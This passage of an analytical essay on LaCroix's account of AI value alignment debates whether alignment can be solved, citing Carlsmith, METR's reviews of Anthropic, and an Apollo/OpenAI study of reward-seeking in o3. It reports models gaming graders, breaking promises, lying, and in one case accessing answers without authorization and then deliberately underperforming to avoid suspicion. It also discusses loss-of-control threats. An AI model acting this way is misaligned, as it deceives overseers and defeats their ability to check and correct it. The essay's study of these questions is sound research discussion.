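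LaCroix says that alignment depends on how these institutions work together, and that fixing one problem can worsen another. He does not say which institution should prevail when they conflict, or how sure a regulator should be before allowing a system to operate. His theory also applies to the institutions themselves. One everyday example in his 2022 draft is voters, who delegate to representatives whose plans they can't fully know. Patients who rely on a regulator are in a similar position, because they have delegated a second time in order to control the first delegation. The regulator may still serve them better than the hospital's managers would.

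Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling proposed a way to settle such conflicts in *A matter of principle?* (2025). As LaCroix summarizes it, people do not have to agree on values if they can agree on a procedure for making decisions. If the procedure is inclusive, transparent and fair, the resulting system may count as aligned even though people still disagree about what it should do. For example, patients, doctors and insurers might agree to be bound by a vote on how many false alarms to allow.

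LaCroix replies that agreement on a procedure doesn't address the other two axes. The software could still follow a poor proxy for what the voters chose, and the voters might have no way to check. He also doubts that any real procedure can be completely legitimate, because people with more power or expertise will have more influence over it. He accepts that fair procedures can reduce conflict over who has authority.

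The reply is sound, but it leaves open whether a system is aligned with the people who lose a fair vote. Suppose Northside and Southside agree to let an elected council divide the city's 100 officers, and the council gives them 50 each, though each still wants 60. The city's software remains partly misaligned with each district under LaCroix's structural definition, because it does not pursue what that district wants, but it may count as aligned with both under Gabriel and Keeling's proposal, because both agreed to let the council decide.

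## Does this show that alignment cannot be solved, or has not been?

LaCroix thinks that talk of "solving" the value alignment problem involves a category mistake, which means taking something for a different kind of thing than it is. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who made the term famous, gave the example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is, as if it were another building. In LaCroix's view, people who hope to solve alignment similarly mistake a class of problems, which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent, for a single problem.

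### Can a class of problems have a solution?

LaCroix needs more than the fact that alignment is a class of problems to show that nobody can solve it, because many classes of problem have a general solution. One formula solves all of the infinitely many quadratic equations, such as x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Equations of the fifth degree have no comparable formula, but a computer can still calculate the solutions to any of them to as many decimal places as anyone needs.

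LaCroix's argument depends on two points from the rest of his account, that alignment is relative to someone and that proxies are imperfect. Calling the hope of a solution a category mistake adds nothing to them. The number 2 solves the equation above no matter who is asking, and anyone can check it by substitution (4 − 10 + 6 = 0). With the hospital's tumor software, the patient and the insurer have different standards for a right answer, and neither may be able to state theirs exactly.

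A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, reaches the same conclusion partly for another reason, which is that people and AI systems both keep changing. It compares alignment to marriage, which couples have to keep renegotiating. LaCroix similarly predicts that any fixed solution will eventually fail as systems drift from the conditions their designers assumed. One reader of the post objected that a system good at managing and renegotiating would itself be the solution. A thermostat is such a solution, since it keeps a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather. But if two people share the room and one wants 17 degrees, they still have to decide who gets to set the thermostat.

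### Solved well enough

People who hope to solve alignment often mean something short of perfection. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) defines a solution to the problem for superintelligent AI, meaning systems vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. On his definition, people have solved the problem if they build superintelligent agents, can safely get them to use their main beneficial abilities, and gain access to most of the benefits of such AI without a "loss of control". In a loss of control, AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and become dominant, leaving people sidelined or dead.

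Carlsmith explicitly doesn't require "complete alignment", meaning AI that fully shares the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. Those who think it necessary usually imagine a superintelligence that pursues its long-term goals without limit and lets nobody correct it, so that a small error in its goals would ruin the future. Carlsmith doubts several parts of this story. He thinks people can probably limit what such a system can do and give it motives that work like rules (such as not lying), and that they should keep the ability to shut it down. His definition also doesn't require safety to last forever.

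If LaCroix is right, a sufficiently complex system is always somewhat misaligned. Carlsmith's definition requires only that misalignment stay below the level at which people lose control, so a system could meet it while still being somewhat misaligned. Similarly, a town can solve the problem of lead in its drinking water without removing every atom of lead. LaCroix can hardly object to thresholds in general, since he wants people to ask whether a system is aligned enough.

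LaCroix would also ask for whom the problem is solved. This is a weak objection to the part of Carlsmith's definition about losing control because, as Carlsmith says, the central cases would look horribly wrong to basically everyone involved. It is a stronger objection to the part about benefits, which requires only that some people have access to them. Carlsmith accepts that a dictator whose AI general invades a neighboring country on his orders has not lost control of the AI. But LaCroix uses "principals" broadly enough to include the people of the invaded country, and for them the system is about as misaligned as it could be. Carlsmith leaves such harms to other work and says that solving the problem in his sense is far from enough.

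LaCroix could also ask how anyone would verify that a system had met Carlsmith's standard. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. A company could therefore meet the standard without being able to prove it, or sincerely but wrongly claim to have met it. This is a serious objection to any claim that the problem is solved, but it doesn't show that nobody can solve it.

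If people followed Nyrup and used "value alignment problem" only for the objectives axis, the conflict between patient and insurer would no longer count against a solution, and LaCroix would lose his most secure argument. He would have to rely on the claim that nobody can specify an objective exactly, which is a better reason to expect some error than to expect too much error. The dictator's general would count as aligned if it did what the dictator wanted. The narrower usage is close to what the optimists mean by alignment, and it would make the claim that alignment is solved easier to test.

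### Have current methods already done it?

Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked at the AI safety organizations Redwood Research and FAR.AI. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), he quit his safety job in December because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, posted under the username agarriga, he says he is fairly, though not fully, convinced that developers' current tools "will probably suffice".

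He expected reinforcement learning to make models pursue goals that people don't share. He observes that developers have instead used more and more of it, and models have become better at following developers' intentions, which usually but not always include what users want. He cites a test in which a model acting as a trader made an illegal trade under pressure from its managers. The model almost never did this when its instructions strongly discouraged such behavior, and almost always misbehaved when they encouraged it. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector and reduced its lying from 25% to 5%. He also points out that no one has seen a model whose reasoning people can read plotting to take over, and he expects each aligned model to help supervise a slightly more capable successor.

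The trading result shows that the model obeyed a clear prohibition. Such prohibitions help with misconduct people think of in advance, but LaCroix's point about objectives is that people can't think of everything. His question of whom a system is aligned with also applies, since Garriga-Alonso concedes that developers and users sometimes want different things. But Garriga-Alonso's main claim is a prediction about how future models will behave after training, and LaCroix's definition does not show that prediction to be false.

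Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, then a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He gives his reasons in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue with Vals that he wrote under his pen name, davidad. He thinks language models start with a fairly good idea of what it means to be good because they first learn from human writing. He compares this to being in the right "basin". He expects models that start with roughly the right values to move toward better ones as they improve themselves, much as a marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. He doesn't think current models are flawless, and he called the remaining 5–8% "unacceptable".

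His estimate later fell below 5%, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast in which he describes questioning each new model to see whether it was becoming wise. He admits that he can't pass this evidence on to anyone else. Other researchers remain much more worried. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported estimates in September of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher.

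LaCroix's argument doesn't help us choose between 5% and 20%. Almost everyone would rather not be killed, so whose values count hardly matters here. It matters much more in judging what Dalrymple considers a good outcome. He thinks it would be a mistake for recognizably human institutions to keep control of the distant future, and on the podcast he accepted the gradual disempowerment of biological humans as inevitable and not necessarily bad. Many people would call that a failure of alignment, even if nobody died.

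Transformer replied to both men that the hardest part was still to come. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told the publication that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because models weren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected many methods to break down once models were far beyond human ability. Greenblatt and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also doubted that companies would do enough on their own. Russell thought safe AI was possible but would not happen without regulation, and Greenblatt thought international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7%. Both share LaCroix's interest in institutions, though they don't use his definition.

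Transformer published its article in early 2026, and models have become much more capable since. In October the evaluation group METR published a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

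Limited capability is a less lasting reassurance than good alignment. Suppose one company is 99% sure that its models are well behaved, and thinks that badly behaved ones would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time. Its risk is 1% × 10%, or 0.1%. A second company thinks its models are 50% likely to be badly behaved, but that such models would succeed only 0.2% of the time. Its risk is 50% × 0.2%, which is also 0.1%. If new models raised the chance of success to 60% for both companies, the first company's risk would rise to 0.6% and the second's to 30%.

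A verdict that risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited could apply to either of these two companies, and those limits may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

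### Goals that nobody wrote down

LaCroix differs from technical AI safety researchers mainly on where a system's goals come from. He holds that artificial agents have no values of their own, only the objectives that people program into them.

Many safety researchers think a system can also learn a goal that nobody specified, which they call inner misalignment. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so an agent that ran right earned as much reward as one that looked for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it.

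LaCroix could put this case on the objectives axis, because he counts training data as a proxy, and levels with the coin always on the right are a poor proxy for levels in general. But as Nyrup notes, LaCroix's official definition mentions only the objective function, which correctly rewarded the coin. LaCroix instead matches inner alignment to the information axis. When a model does well in training and then behaves unpredictably, he attributes the misalignment to the principal's inability to observe or interpret the model's internal state. But even if the researchers had looked inside the agent and seen that it had learned to run right, it would have kept running right until they retrained it.

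In a July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for a learned goal of this kind in a much more capable system, OpenAI's o3, using versions from different stages of its training. An automated grader scores a model's answers, and those scores determine its reward. A model that tries to please the grader is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, it acts just like a model that tries to do what they want.

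The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents with those preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They didn't state the grader's preferences in the instructions, because the model might have disbelieved them or suspected a test.

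| How often the model broke its promise | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier version of o3** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Later version of o3** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was honest mostly when it believed that honesty would earn reward. In 14 coding evaluations of style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the models also tended to side with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied. All these versions came from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, so the figures don't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave.

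They do count against part of Garriga-Alonso's case. He saw models follow their developers better as reinforcement learning increased, but in these results more of it had the opposite effect. The good behavior he saw may therefore depend on other training. Dalrymple's account fits the result better. He calls o3 "a pathological liar" and blames too much reinforcement learning on tasks where the model only has to pass a test. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's record of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

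The study also poses a problem for LaCroix, who writes that a model cannot distinguish between a proxy and the task it stands for. The later version of o3 often described the conflict between the two in its written reasoning, but still did what it predicted the grader would reward. In this respect it is more like the mechanic than LaCroix's 2026 account allows, since the mechanic also knows what the owner wants and has something to gain by doing otherwise. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may stop behaving as intended when nobody is checking, a situation economists call moral hazard.

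LaCroix can still deny that o3 has values, because the study defines reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader, which doesn't require the model to want anything. But even if a system has no inherent values, it doesn't follow that it pursues only what people programmed into it. His framework could cover goals that arise during training if he widened the objectives axis to include what a system has learned to pursue.

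LaCroix would have little reason to refuse, since he says his account complements technical work rather than replacing it. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model shows in particular settings, not as a trait it has or lacks, which fits his view that alignment comes in degrees. Their method would also be useful for his information axis, because it reveals a difference that ordinary tests can miss. In some of their tests, they left out the grader and set users' preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership, and found that training changed little. They did not try to settle whose preferences the model ought to follow, which is a question for LaCroix's principals axis.
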